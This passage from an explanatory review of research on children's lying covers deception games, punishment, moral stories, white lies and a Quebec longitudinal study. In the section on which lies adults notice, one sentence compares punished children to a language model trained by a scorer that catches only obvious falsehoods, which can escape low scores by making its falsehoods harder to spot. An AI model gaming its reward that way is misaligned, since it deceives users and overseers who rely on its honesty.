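The quick learning supports Simpson and colleagues, since these children could use the trick once someone had explained it. The improvement on the tests is more surprising, because in the longitudinal study by Wang and colleagues, children who lied more did not go on to do better on false-belief tests. Four days of teaching may have an effect that ordinary practice at lying does not, but there are simpler explanations. To win the popcorn game, a child has to hold back the true answer and keep track of what the adult knows, and the tests measure much the same skills. The control children may also have become discouraged after days of losing and tried less hard on the tests.

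### Deception or a rule for winning

All of these children, like those in the sticker game, could just have been repeating a winning move. According to Goushiki, Russell's group suggested in 1991 that children might learn to win a hiding game through practice, which would be more like learning to ride a bicycle than forming an idea of what a mind is. Samuels and colleagues also thought children could win the windows task just by pointing to the box they didn't want.

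It is also unclear whether anyone is deceived, because the adult in the cup game follows a script. By the tenth day the child has misled her dozens of times, and she can hardly still believe what the child tells her. The child may still be trying to deceive her, but could equally think of this as a game in which both players know what is going on.

Older players can win a deception game without being able to say what the opponent will do. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review of research on deception by autistic people, describes a study of 14 autistic adolescents and adults. Six of them passed a deception game, but only two of those six correctly predicted where the opponent would look for the object. Six is a very small sample, and some may have found the question harder than the game. Still, a three-year-old may also win such a game without knowing why.

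In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) asked 50 children between two and a half and five to help a doll hide treasure in one of several containers. The doll left inky footprints, which the children could wipe away or add to with a false trail. Even some children under three used these tricks, and the researchers concluded that these children understood false beliefs. Critics replied that the children might only have wanted to keep whoever was looking for the treasure away from it, or might have enjoyed wiping up ink.

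Sodian and three colleagues therefore compared misleading the seeker with helping them. Most four-year-olds wiped away the footprints when they were supposed to mislead and left them alone when they were supposed to help. Three-year-olds did not consistently distinguish between the two. Hala, Chandler and Fritz ran a similar comparison and found no difference between the ages. Sodian later suggested that their two conditions were not equivalent, because footprints led to the treasure in the misleading condition but the helping condition had none.

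The cup game could include the same kind of comparison. In some rounds, the child could play with a partner who shares every treat she finds. A child who has learned only to indicate the empty cup would mislead this partner too, and neither would get the treat. In other rounds, the opponent could openly watch the child hide the treat, which would make deception pointless. The four-year-olds in Klafka's research took account of what a listener knew, but they had not learned to lie a few months earlier by playing for treats.

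The 2015 experiment is the best evidence that understanding other minds helps children deceive, because the lessons about pencil boxes did not mention cups or treats. If children had learned only a rule for the cup game, the lessons should not have helped them. But the researchers measured lying with the same game before and after the training. A child who deceives a stranger about a hidden candy may not deny breaking a cup at home, where the listener can get angry and the lie is not part of a game.

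Gao and colleagues found evidence of a wider effect, although they studied much older children and a different kind of lie. They gave 115 Chinese schoolchildren a disappointing gift and left out the 35 who already lied politely about it. Another 14 did not complete the training or the later test. The researchers randomly assigned the remaining 66, aged nine and ten, to two groups. Once a week for four weeks, one group discussed stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, bluffing and joking, including what the characters believed about each other's thoughts. The researchers removed a story about a white lie so that the children could not copy it. The other group discussed stories about physical events.

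Two weeks after the last session, the children who had talked about thoughts were more likely than the others to tell a polite lie about the gift. They had no sweets to win and no repeated rounds in which to learn a rule. However, each group had all its lessons together with one student teacher, so some of the difference could come from the teachers or how the children in each group got on. The effect had faded six months later. The trained children may have gone back to saying what they thought, or the others may have started telling polite lies without any lessons, much as the control children in the cup game learned to deceive by playing it.

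## How adults' punishment, example and teaching change children's honesty

Parents and teachers scold children for misleading them, praise them for telling the truth and tell lies of their own. The adult in the cup game does none of these things. Researchers have tried to find out how much they affect what children say. They can randomly assign children to hear a moral story or a small lie, but not to be beaten or to be raised by particular parents, so the evidence on harsh punishment and family life is weaker.

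### Two schools in West Africa

In 2011 Talwar and Lee published a natural experiment on punishment. They compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same neighbourhood that already punished children differently. According to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), teachers at one school routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them in front of their classmates, sometimes for forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other used time-outs and scoldings, and sent children to the principal for anything serious. HuffPost reported that the country, which Talwar and Lee did not name, had banned corporal punishment in public schools but still allowed it in private ones.

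An experimenter who had grown up locally ran the peeking game, and most children at both schools peeked. Carol Church, writing for the University of Florida, reports that 94 percent of the peekers at the punitive school lied, compared with 54 percent at the other school. The experimenter then asked the liars what the toy was. By HuffPost's rounded figures, about 30 percent of the liars at the punitive school named it, compared with about 70 percent at the other. Together, these figures imply that about 66 of every 100 peekers at the punitive school denied peeking and did not give themselves away by naming the toy, compared with about 16 at the other school.

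The second result surprised Talwar and Lee, because earlier studies had found that children in punitive surroundings tend to fall behind in cognitive development. The preschoolers at the punitive school kept up their lies at least as well as six- and seven-year-olds had in other experiments. The real gap in lying ability between the schools may be even larger. Nearly every peeker at the punitive school lied, so the liars there probably included some children who would have confessed elsewhere, and those children were probably less able liars.

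Lee suggests that a harsh environment makes children try anything that will help them survive. He also says that corporal punishment improves children's lying skills, but the results do not separate skill from motivation. A child who expects a beating may have more reason to think before answering than one who expects a scolding. Some frightened children may also have just said as little as possible. In the Polish study, most of the toddlers who admitted peeking did not name the toy either. But some children at the punitive school went beyond keeping quiet and deliberately gave a wrong answer.

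It is also possible that the schools' discipline did not cause the difference. Parents chose these schools, and parents who choose a school that uses the stick may also hit their children at home. Harsh treatment would then still be the cause, but it might be the parents' rather than the school's. Or parents may have wanted a strict school because their child already misbehaved and lied about it. Talwar and Lee chose schools in one neighbourhood, which removes some differences between the families. But with only one school of each kind, they could not separate the effect of punishment from anything else unusual about either school.

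### Threats, harsh parents and strict parents

In *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2014), Talwar, Arruda and Yachison gave the peeking task to 372 children aged four to eight, some of whom expected a punishment. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter told some children that she would be happy if they told the truth, told others that they would be happy with themselves if they did, and made no appeal to the rest.

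McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014) reports that 251 children peeked and 167 of them lied about it. Children who heard that the truth would please the experimenter told it more often than those who heard no appeal. The threat of punishment made such appeals less effective, and Talwar concludes that it can make children less likely to tell the truth when an adult encourages them to. Younger children cared more about pleasing the adult, while older children were more likely to tell the truth because they thought it was right.

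This supports one half of the West African result, because parents' choice of school cannot explain a difference between experimental conditions. A threat during a short game may affect whether a child confesses, but we cannot learn from it whether years of beatings make children better liars, which is the other half of the result.

Two long-term studies of ordinary families, announced by the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026), both linked strict or punitive parenting with more dishonesty in children. In one, harsh punishment such as slapping or spanking at age seven predicted more deception at eight, and deception at eight predicted harsher punishment at nine. The researchers think that strict parenting makes children overly critical of themselves, so they lie because they feel they must not make mistakes. A simpler explanation is that these children lie to avoid punishment. If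 self-criticism is the reason, they should also lie to people who cannot punish them.

The Singapore result also makes correlations measured at a single time harder to interpret. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022), 196 children aged nine to eleven played a trivia game in which they could cheat, and those with rejecting parents lied more. Rejection may lead a child to lie, but parents may also become colder towards a child who keeps lying to them.

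None of this shows that parents should have fewer rules. Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2021), in *Socialization of lying scale*, cite a 2015 study that linked parental control to less lying among preschoolers. Prodan and colleagues cite research linking deception to too little supervision and discipline, and a review of 13 studies that linked lying to low warmth and poor communication between parent and child. "Control" can mean knowing where a child is and enforcing a bedtime, or it can mean hitting, and these could plausibly have opposite effects.

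### Stories about honesty

Many adults try to teach honesty with stories. To test whether this works, the experimenter in the peeking task tells a story just before asking whether the child peeked. The story can therefore affect only the child's answer, not whether the child peeks.

Kang Lee and colleagues published the first such experiment in 2014, with Canadian children aged three to seven. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with stories about Chinese figures. In one story, a boy called Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, a boy called Sima Guang falsely claims to have found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him for lying. A control group heard about a man who got up early to practise with his sword. *The Influence of Different Types of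 Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) used the stories of George Washington and the cherry tree, the boy who cried wolf, and the tortoise and the hare.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | Story in which an adult praises honesty | Story in which a lie ends badly | Unrelated story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang Lee and colleagues (ages 3 to 7) | Peekers who confessed | 50% | No significant difference from the unrelated story | About 30% |
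| Sai and colleagues (ages 5 to 6) | Peekers who confessed | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| Liang and colleagues (ages 7 to 11) | All children who answered truthfully | 79% | 57% | 43% |

The percentages in the last row are not comparable with the others, because Liang and colleagues counted children as honest if they either confessed to peeking or truthfully said they hadn't peeked. Their groups could therefore differ partly because, by chance, more children in one of them had not peeked at the toy. The 57 percent for the story of the boy who cried wolf is also a correction. The paper reports 47 percent, against 28 percent in the control group, but these are evidently the figures for the seven- and eight-year-olds alone. Adding up the three age groups gives 30 truthful children out of 53, or 57 percent, which matches the paper's statistical test.

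All three experiments found that praise for honesty in a story made children more truthful. They found no reliable effect of stories in which a lie ends badly, though such stories may still have one. Liang and colleagues also told 50 children a version of the Washington story in which George does not own up and his father takes away his axe, and 60 percent of them answered truthfully. The rates for this story and the wolf story were both above the control group's 43 percent, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The new version is a better comparison than the wolf story because it changes only what George does and what follows. But they appear to have reused the control group from their first experiment instead of assigning new children to both conditions.

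The stories in Sai and colleagues' experiment differ in more than their endings. Guo Moruo admits breaking a rule, which is what the experimenter wants the child to do. Sima Guang takes credit for an idea, so his story is less relevant to a child who has just peeked. Sai and colleagues suggest another reason why stories about punished lies do little: children may already be worried that telling the truth will get them into trouble. A story about punishment is unlikely to reassure them.

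The experimenter's words after the story may matter too. In Liang and colleagues' study, the experimenter asked for the truth "just like George Washington in the story", and Sai and colleagues cite a study in which stories worked only if an adult encouraged the child to be like the hero. But Sai and colleagues' own experimenter gave no such encouragement, and 13 of 36 children still confessed, compared with three of 36 in the control group. In a second experiment, she said she would be happy if the child told the truth. Five of 35 peekers confessed after this appeal alone, and 13 of 35 confessed when she told the story about the flowers first, about the same share as with the story alone.

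The Washington story could hardly have made the eleven-year-olds in Liang and colleagues' study more truthful. Seven of the eight in the control group told the truth without hearing it, and all nine who heard it also told the truth. Liang and colleagues instead say the story does not work at that age because of the children's stage of moral development.

Other attempts to repeat the 2014 result have had mixed success. Sai and colleagues list two Canadian experiments in which stories made children more truthful about someone else's misdeed, a Romanian one in which stories had no effect at ages three to six, and one from Singapore in which they worked at three and four but not at five and six. Even when a story works, most children may still lie, as did 64 percent of the peekers in Sai and colleagues' experiment who heard that Guo Moruo's uncle had praised him. The experimenters also asked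 their question within minutes of the story, and a child who confesses then may well lie the next day.

### Adults who lie to children

In *Follow the liar* (2014), Hays and Carver studied how an adult's lie affects children's honesty. The experimenter lied to half of the children before the peeking task. She later left each child alone with the toy for 90 seconds, then came back and asked the child to tell the truth, according to UC San Diego's *lied to children more likely to cheat and lie*. Among five- to seven-year-olds who had not been lied to, about 60 percent peeked, and about 60 percent of the peekers lied. Among those who had been lied to, nearly 80 percent peeked, and nearly 90 percent of the peekers lied.

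The figures imply that 36 of every 100 children lied in the first group and about 72 in the second. The extra peeking explains only part of the increase. If the experimenter's lie had only tempted 20 more children in every 100 to peek, and all 20 had then lied, there would have been 56 liars. So the experimenter's lie must also have made children who would have peeked anyway more likely to lie.

Children under five lied about half the time whether or not the experimenter had lied to them. The British Psychological Society says they may not have understood that she had lied. This would fit other evidence about children of this age, since a child who has trouble understanding false beliefs may not recognise an attempt to create one.

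The older children might have been copying the experimenter, or they might have felt that someone who lied to them did not deserve the truth. If children copy lying in general, a parent who lies to a neighbour also sets an example, whereas under the second explanation only lies told to the child would matter. Having one adult lie and another ask about the toy would help to distinguish the two explanations.

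Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman cite a 2009 survey by Heyman and colleagues in which 74 percent of parents said they taught their children that lying was never acceptable, and 88 percent said they had lied to their child, so at least 62 percent reported doing both. In a later survey, most parents in the United States and China said they lied to make their children behave, for example by falsely threatening to leave them alone in a public place. These surveys rely on what parents remember and are willing to admit, so the real rates of lying are probably higher. They also cannot show how the lies affected children, so the experiment by Hays and Carver is important even though it tested only one lie by a stranger.

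Children notice when adults do not do as they say. McGill University's *Experts* (2026) describes a study in which 127 children aged 5 to 12 judged parents in stories. When a parent's actions conflicted with what the parent said about honesty, the children relied more on the actions to predict how another child would behave, and they thought worse of the parent. This confirms that children expect parents' behaviour to influence others more than their words do. McGill University presents it as confirmation that behaviour does carry more weight, but the researchers did not test whether the children themselves became less honest.

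### What parents say they teach

Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman developed the Socialization of Lying scale because researchers had no standard way to measure what parents teach about lying. They took 27 statements from an earlier survey in which parents had answered in their own words, and asked 307 parents to rate each from one to four. They then used factor analysis, a method that groups statements by how closely people's answers to them go together. This left 23 statements in four groups:

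- what parents believe and directly teach about honesty
- whether they encourage lies or tell them in front of the child
- what they do when the child lies
- whether they consider the child's lying a problem

The ratings show the same mixed messages as Heyman's surveys. The statement "I teach my child that it is important to be truthful" averaged 3.83 out of 4. Encouraging a child to lie to protect someone's feelings averaged 2.50, near the middle of the scale, and encouraging a lie about the child's age to get a cheaper ticket averaged 1.47.

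The researchers then gave the scale to the parents of 124 other children, aged 3 to 12, and tested the children. Forty-six of them peeked at an answer in a game. The parents' reports of their teaching, example and use of consequences didn't predict which of these children lied about peeking. Only the parents' view of the child's lying predicted this. Each extra point on that part of the scale multiplied the odds of lying by about 12, but the data are consistent with anything from almost no increase to a factor of more than 120.

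This does not show that teaching and example don't matter. A study of 46 children has a good chance of detecting only fairly strong correlations, of about 0.4 or more, and few things about a child are that closely linked to a single answer about peeking. The four statements about consequences also don't form a consistent measure. They combine threatening a child with consequences and talking about lying, and the experiments on punishment and appeals suggest that these may have opposite effects.

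Parents of older children reported encouraging lies more and punishing them more, so age could produce misleading correlations in a sample of children aged 3 to 12. The parents may also be responding to what the child already does, as in the survey where parents who deceived their toddlers more also reported more deception by the toddlers.

### Permission to deceive

Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Gail Heyman found that children lied less when they were given permission to lie. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since if adults' disapproval keeps children from lying, permission should make them lie more. Hedrih (2026), in *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission*, describes the three experiments in their paper, *The Permission Paradox*. The researchers tested children in Singapore with the cup game, played for stickers. Before the main game, the experimenter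 told some of the children that giving a wrong answer is usually bad, but that this game's rules allowed right and wrong answers and they could say whatever they wanted to win. The control group did not hear this.

The first experiment had 124 children aged three to six, and those with permission lied less. The second left out three-year-olds, whom the instruction had not seemed to affect, and the planned analysis of its 99 children showed no significant difference. A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for how often each child had lied in the practice rounds. They therefore committed in advance to this analysis for a third experiment, with 56 children aged five and six, and again found less lying among those with permission. The third result is the strongest evidence because the researchers could not choose the analysis after seeing the data. The effect is probably not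 large, though, since children in both groups lied between 60 and 80 percent of the time.

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations. When the experimenter said that a wrong answer is "usually" bad, she may have reminded children of a rule they had not been thinking about. Or the children may have suspected that the permission was a secret test of their honesty. The researchers conclude that moral concerns still influence children in a game where adults would think such concerns do not apply. Hedrih adds that children may have thought the experimenter now expected a lie, so that the truth would fool her. That seems less likely, because a child who told the truth for this reason would lose the sticker at once and have little reason to do it again.

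In these experiments, an adult combined permission to say anything to win with a reminder that lying is bad, so the results don't show the effect of each part. Another group could hear only the permission. If these children lied at least as much as the control group, the reminder, rather than the permission, would probably explain the combined instruction's effect.

The result also makes it less likely that the lessons with the trick pencil box increased lying by suggesting that fooling people was allowed. If explicit permission does not increase lying, a vague hint is less likely to, although the trick box lessons included no reminder that lying is bad.

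### Which lies adults notice

Adults can respond only to the lies they notice, and without other evidence they are bad at noticing them. Talwar has shown hundreds of people videos of children who may or may not be lying. According to a book extract from VPM (2009), an American public broadcaster, the viewers did no better than chance overall. They also consistently believed girls more than boys, although boys do not lie more often, and were more suspicious of younger children and introverts, although both lie less.

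An adult who can't tell whether children are lying will scold honest children as often as liars. A shy child who tells the truth may get more blame than a confident child who lies. Children can learn from this that adults are unfair, but not that they are better off telling the truth.

Parents know things that strangers don't, such as what was in the biscuit tin this morning and how the child has behaved over the years. In the study that used the Socialization of Lying scale, parents' concern about a child's lying was at least somewhat related to whether the child lied to an experimenter. But a parent who knows that a child often lies can still misjudge whether the child is lying now.

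Adults are much better at detecting a child's lie when the child says something that gives it away, as in Talwar and Lee's 2002 experiment. An adult who punishes the lies they detect is therefore mostly punishing slips, such as naming a toy the child claims not to have seen. The child can avoid the next punishment by confessing, but also by keeping quiet about the toy. Developers have a similar problem when they train a language model with a scorer that catches only obvious falsehoods, because the model can avoid a low score by being honest or by making its falsehoods less obvious.

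A simple calculation shows when lying would pay. Suppose that confessing costs the child *c*, that getting caught in a lie costs *k*, and that the adult catches a share *q* of the lies. The average cost of a lie is *qk*, so the child does better by lying whenever

*qk* < *c*

If an adult punishes a caught lie and a confession equally (*k* = *c*), a child can expect less punishment for lying than for confessing, unless the adult catches every lie. For confessing to bring less punishment on average, *k* must be more than *c*/*q*, where *q* is the chance that a lie is caught. At the school without corporal punishment, about 70 percent of the liars named the toy. If naming it meant getting caught, *k* would have to be more than 1.4 times *c*. At the punitive school, only about 30 percent named it, so *k* would have to be more than 3.3 times *c*. As children get better at lying, adults who rely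 on punishment must punish lies more harshly, which may frighten children into lying more carefully.

Three-year-olds do not do this arithmetic, and children also tell the truth out of affection, habit or guilt. But a child who learns only from consequences would be pushed in the same direction. The calculation also suggests an easier solution, which is to lower *c*. If a child loses nothing by confessing, even a small chance of getting caught makes honesty the better choice. In the stories that made children more truthful, the adult praises the boy who owns up, and that praise may be why the stories worked.

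## Polite lies, peers and lying from school age to adulthood

Adults praise children for admitting a misdeed, but don't always want them to be honest about a present. Scimex's *Inconvenient truth-tellers* describes a study in which 267 adults in the north-eastern United States watched videos of children aged 6 to 15 lying or telling the truth. In one scene, a child lied about the hiding place of a sister who was in trouble with their parents. In others, children told white lies to spare someone's feelings. The adults tended to prefer white lies to blunt truths. According to one comment on the results, adults tell children that lying is wrong, but children find that people sometimes mistake honesty for unkindness.

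Williams traces this conflict to two rules of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people expect speakers to be truthful. The linguist Eve Sweetser added that they expect speakers to be friendly and to help rather than harm. A child who praises an ugly sweater breaks Grice's rule to keep Sweetser's.

### The disappointing gift

Psychologists study polite lies by giving children something they don't want. In Williams's version, an experimenter asks the child to rank five prizes, from a colourful slinky down to a knitted sock. Later, another adult hands the child a box, says she picked the prize herself, and leaves to make a phone call. The child opens the box and finds a prize from the bottom of the list. When the giver comes back, she asks how the child likes the prize, what the child likes about it, and what the child plans to do with it. After she leaves, the first experimenter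 returns, asks again how the child likes the prize, and offers to swap it.

This last conversation lets researchers identify a lie, as the hidden camera does in the peeking task. A child who tells the giver the sock is nice and then tells the other adult it isn't has told a polite lie.

In a 2007 experiment by Talwar, Murphy and Lee with children aged 3 to 11, most of the children who received a disappointing gift lied to the giver about liking it. Older children lied more often and were more likely to name something they liked about the gift. In one of Talwar's studies, the gift was a bar of soap, according to the McGill Reporter's *True lies* (2004).

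Of Williams's 79 children, aged 6 to 12, 47 (59.5 percent) lied, and 25 of those 47 backed up the lie with a plausible answer. Older children were better at backing up a lie but no more likely to tell one. This fits the 2007 result if polite lying increases mostly before the age of six. The rate also depends on who the children are and how the experimenter runs the task. At the start of Gao's training experiment, fewer than a third of the schoolchildren lied politely about the gift.

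Williams's 53 percent is not directly comparable with the share of children who show leakage control after peeking at a toy, because the two tasks are scored differently. In the peeking task, "I don't know" counts as a success because it protects the lie. In the gift task, it counts as a failure because a child asked what is nice about the sock has to support the lie. Williams also counted "I would give them to my brother" as a failure, although a tactful adult might say something similar.

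In Talwar and Lee's *Emergence of White-Lie Telling in Children* (2002), an experimenter with a visible mark on her nose asked children aged three to seven, "Do I look okay for the photo?" Most said she did. Students who watched the videos could not distinguish these children from others who had seen her with a clean nose. But a three-year-old may say "yes" out of habit rather than to be kind, and very young children's denials are open to similar doubt.

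Even an older child who praises the sock may only want to avoid an awkward moment. Popliger, Talwar and Crossman tested this in 2011 by letting some children swap the gift whatever they said about it, while others would lose the chance to swap if they claimed to like it. Preschoolers told fewer polite lies than schoolchildren, especially when lying meant keeping the bad gift. Schoolchildren who gave up the swap by lying were evidently not doing it to get a better gift, though they might still have wanted the giver to think well of them.

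In *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (2015), an adult showed children her artwork and was either sad or indifferent about it. Children aged seven and over were more likely to tell a white lie when she was sad, which politeness alone would not explain. Five-year-olds showed only a weak tendency to do the same. Children of every age told more white lies after seeing an adult tell one, so the younger ones were evidently able to tell them once they had seen it done.

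Older children also consider whether a lie would help the other person. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, nine- to eleven-year-olds told more white lies than four- and five-year-olds. But they were also more willing to tell the truth when it would help someone with a long-term goal, particularly if that person was out of the room. Both age groups told more white lies in the person's presence. The researchers attribute this to "face culture", a concern with how people appear in front of others. A simpler explanation is that children have little reason to tell a lie to spare someone's feelings when that person can't hear it.

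### Lying to win something for someone else

A child can also lie to get another person a prize. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, adapted the two-cup game to test this. They showed 109 Chinese preschoolers a photograph of a child of their own age and sex who could not come that day, and asked them to play for that child. The experimenter always looked under the cup the player pointed to, and the absent child won the prize if it was the wrong one.

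Three-year-olds misled her 1.7 times out of ten on average, four-year-olds 5.0 times and five-year-olds 6.7 times. In the first sessions of the longitudinal studies by Zhao and Wang, children aged nearly four and four and a half lied four to five times out of ten for their own stickers. So four-year-olds seem to lie about as readily for an absent child as for themselves, while three-year-olds seem much less willing. This comparison is only suggestive because the samples are small and the children came from different schools.

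Children who understood false beliefs lied more for the absent child (a correlation of 0.27 after controlling for age), and so did those who were better at naming a story character's feelings (0.29). The reported statistics imply that these analyses covered only about 72 of the 109 children. Sharing the character's feelings, as opposed to naming them, did not help predict who lied.

It is doubtful whether the children were being generous. The experimenter had taught them in practice rounds that they won whenever she guessed wrong, so a child could mislead her just to win the game. The children also took each prize away from the experimenter. Zhang and colleagues could test for generosity by adding a version in which nobody gets the prize. If children lied as often in that version, they would probably be playing to win.

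An earlier experiment by Talwar's group avoids this problem, but in it an adult told the children what to say. Each preschooler beat an experimenter in every round of a game. The experimenter then asked the child to tell the other experimenter that she had won, so that she could have a sticker. Forty-five percent of the children did, which meant giving up their own win.

### Modest lies in China

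Cultures differ in which lies they encourage. Modesty is a major virtue in China, and the official third-grade language textbook includes a parable about the trouble boasting causes. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Fu and colleagues in which Chinese children aged 7 to 11 sometimes denied their own good deeds to seem modest, and did so more as they got older. In Western countries, people may approve of such lies but don't generally expect them.

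Ma and colleagues asked what Chinese people think of someone who lies out of modesty. They told 97 children aged 5 to 11 and 49 adults about two pupils who each got two out of four questions right. In one story, the rest of the class had got all four right. One pupil told the truth and the other claimed to have got all four right. Nearly everyone preferred the honest pupil, and 99 percent of the children and 88 percent of the adults thought that pupil deserved more praise.

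In the other story, the rest of the class had got everything wrong, and the liar claimed to have done the same. Sixty-nine percent of the children and 51 percent of the adults thought the honest pupil deserved more praise. Sixty-four percent of the children but only 37 percent of the adults thought people would like the honest pupil more, although the adult figure could be due to chance. Overall, both age groups still rated the honest pupil as warmer and more competent, and a further study with new participants found the same preference for honesty.

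Participants who recognised the liar as the more modest pupil favoured the honest one much less. Ma and colleagues conclude that understanding modesty softens people's judgement of modest lies. For the children, this conclusion is less convincing than it sounds. Only 42 percent of them said they knew what modesty meant, yet 88 percent correctly picked the honest pupil as more modest in the story about boasting. In the story about the modest lie, only 56 percent picked correctly. We would expect these results if many children knew only that modesty is good and attributed it to whichever pupil they liked. A child who preferred the honest pupil would then answer correctly in the boasting story but not in the one about the modest lie, and the child's preference would explain the answers about modesty, rather than the reverse. The researchers asked about modesty last, so they can't rule this out.

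All the participants were Chinese, so the study cannot show how much Chinese children differ from others. It also measured what participants think of liars rather than whether they themselves lie.

### Peers and siblings

There is much less evidence on how other children affect lying than on how parents do. Most of it shows that children lie to impress their peers or spare their feelings, but little of it shows whether children learn to lie from each other.

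Ma and colleagues cite two examples of children lying to improve their reputation. In a 2021 study by Klafka and Liszkowski, German preschoolers who had given something away exaggerated the amount to other children. Older research found that children overstated how well they had done at difficult games to win their peers' approval. The preschoolers must have realised that other children admire generosity, which is fairly advanced for an age at which many children still deny peeking at a toy and then give themselves away by naming it.

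In *Other‐Oriented Lie‐Telling and Moral Evaluations During Adolescence* (2026), 818 adolescents, aged 11 to 17 at the start, reported once a year for three years how often they lied to friends for someone else's benefit and how wrong they thought this was. In early adolescence, how often participants told these lies and how wrong they judged them to be each predicted the other later on. Telling such lies may make adolescents more accepting of them, as well as the other way around. Participants also reported how easily they gave in to peers, but a stronger test of peer influence would measure how often their friends lied too, rather than rely only on what participants said about themselves.

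Children might also learn from what happens to a classmate who owns up. The moral stories that made children more truthful are indirect evidence for this, because the hero who confesses is usually a child and is praised by an adult in the story. Seeing a real classmate praised could have a stronger effect, since the child knows the teacher and can expect the same treatment. The effect could also be weaker if the other children resent the classmate for owning up.

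Older siblings give a child someone to copy, compete with and blame. They probably also catch lies a parent would miss, because they were in the room. In the home records, children often blame a brother or sister, but this does not mean the sibling taught them to lie. To find out whether older siblings teach children to lie or just give them someone to blame, researchers would need to record how often the older child lies, then see whether the younger one later uses the same kinds of lie outside the family.

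### Misleading with true statements

Instead of inventing a story, older children can say something true that misleads the listener. *Truthful but Misleading* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) looked for this among 79 Chinese pupils aged 6 to 18. Each pupil listened to ten sounds and wrote down which animal made them, while a laptop behind the pupil showed pictures of the answers. The experimenter told the pupil not to look round, then left for two or three minutes to take a phone call. Five of the sounds came from a synthesiser and matched no animal, so a pupil who wrote "dolphin" for one of them had almost certainly looked.

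When the experimenter came back, he asked whether the pupil had peeked. He then remarked on how hard the impossible items were and asked, "How did you guess correctly?" Of the 51 pupils who had peeked, 42 denied it. Older pupils peeked less, and those who did peek were less likely to deny it.

All the pupils who peeked tried to explain away their success. Thirty-seven credited their own knowledge or reasoning, for example by saying they had seen the animal on television. Thirteen said they had guessed. Eight changed the subject, with remarks such as "The sound was not clear." Some pupils gave more than one of these responses. Older pupils were no more likely than younger ones to credit their knowledge, but each extra year of age multiplied the odds of claiming luck or changing the subject by about 1.3.

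Claiming a lucky guess is safer than citing a television programme, because a teacher can ask which programme it was but can't check whether a guess was lucky. It is still a lie, since a pupil who looked at the picture did not guess. Only a change of subject fits the paper's title. Hu and colleagues define lying as deliberately misleading someone, so they count true remarks that change the subject as lies. On the traditional definition, the pupil who complains about the sound deceives the experimenter if the complaint works, but does not lie.

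Six of the eight pupils who changed the subject had already falsely denied peeking, so their true remarks helped to protect a lie rather than replace it. With only eight cases, the increase with age is also uncertain, and some of these pupils may have changed the subject because they were flustered. Stronger evidence would come from a situation where a true but misleading answer is available from the start, as it was for Mary when John asked about her ex-boyfriend.

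Six pupils admitted peeking but understated how often they had done it. A researcher who recorded only whether pupils confessed or lied would have counted these six as honest.

### Three thousand children in Quebec

Laboratory tasks show only what a child does in a few minutes, so Victoria Talwar and six colleagues used long-term records to examine whether childhood lying leads to trouble later. The records came from a study of children who attended French-language kindergartens in Quebec between 1986 and 1988. The sample of 3,017 included 2,000 children chosen at random and 1,017 chosen because they had behaviour problems, according to McGill University's *Do lying children grow up to be criminals?* (2026).

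Parents and teachers rated each child's lying several times between the ages of 6 and 19, and their only options were "does not apply", "occasional" and "frequent" (Dolan, 2026, *A 16-year study reveals how childhood lying patterns predict adult outcomes*). Parents also rated aggression at 6 and 19, and teachers rated impulsivity at 12. Trained interviewers assessed the participants at 22 for symptoms of antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of exploiting other people or violating their rights. The researchers also obtained court records of convictions between 13 and 25.

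They then used a statistical method to group children whose ratings followed a similar course over time. They analysed parents' ratings separately from teachers' and found three groups in each set.

| Who rated the child | Group | Share of children | How lying changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Low | 73% | Very low at 7, almost zero by 15 |
| Teachers | Increasing | 22% | Higher at the start, rising to "occasional" by the mid-teens |
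| Teachers | Declining | 5% | Highest at the start, near zero by 15 |
| Parents | Occasional | 58% | Steady and moderate from 6 to 19 |
| Parents | Low | 30% | Low at the start, falling to near zero |
| Parents | Curvilinear | 12% | Moderate at 6, highest at 8 to 10, then falling towards zero |

Children who were more aggressive at six were more likely to end up in the groups that lied more, and so were those whose teachers found them impulsive at 12. Only aggression can be called an early predictor of lying, because teachers had already been rating the children's lying for about five years when they assessed impulsivity.

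In the teachers' ratings, the increasing group later had more antisocial symptoms than the low group, and more convictions for violent and non-violent crimes. This is the study's strongest result, because the ratings came from teachers, while the outcomes came from interviewers and courts. Some convictions may date from the early teens, when teachers were still rating the pupils, so the order of events is not entirely clear. Teachers may also be more likely to suspect a pupil of lying if they know the pupil has been in court.

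Talwar tells parents that most children lie occasionally and grow out of it. The teachers' ratings support this, because lying was at or near zero for 78 percent of the children by age 15. The parents' ratings support it much less, because lying fell towards zero for only 42 percent, and the other 58 percent were still lying occasionally at 19. Of the three parent-rated groups, this majority had the most adult aggression, antisocial symptoms and convictions.

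The rating scale may explain why such a large group did worst. The parents' ratings did not produce a separate group of frequent liars, so any such children were placed in other groups, most likely the occasional one. A few of them could raise that group's average. If so, most children in the group were at no special risk, but the study doesn't show which ones were at risk. Convictions were uncommon overall, even though a third of the sample had entered the study because of behaviour problems.

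The link between lying and later crime could also have other causes, such as family income or problems like anxiety, which the researchers did not account for. The adults rated only how often a child lied, so the researchers could not distinguish a lie about stolen money from a polite lie about a friend's haircut.

Above all, adults can report only the lies they detect. In the peeking task, six- and seven-year-old liars give themselves away much less often than three- and four-year-olds. If adults noticed only the lies that children give away, reported lying would fall by more than a third between those ages, even if children lied just as often. The low groups may include both teenagers who stopped lying and teenagers who only stopped getting caught, since parents and teachers would rate them the same.

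### Skill and frequency

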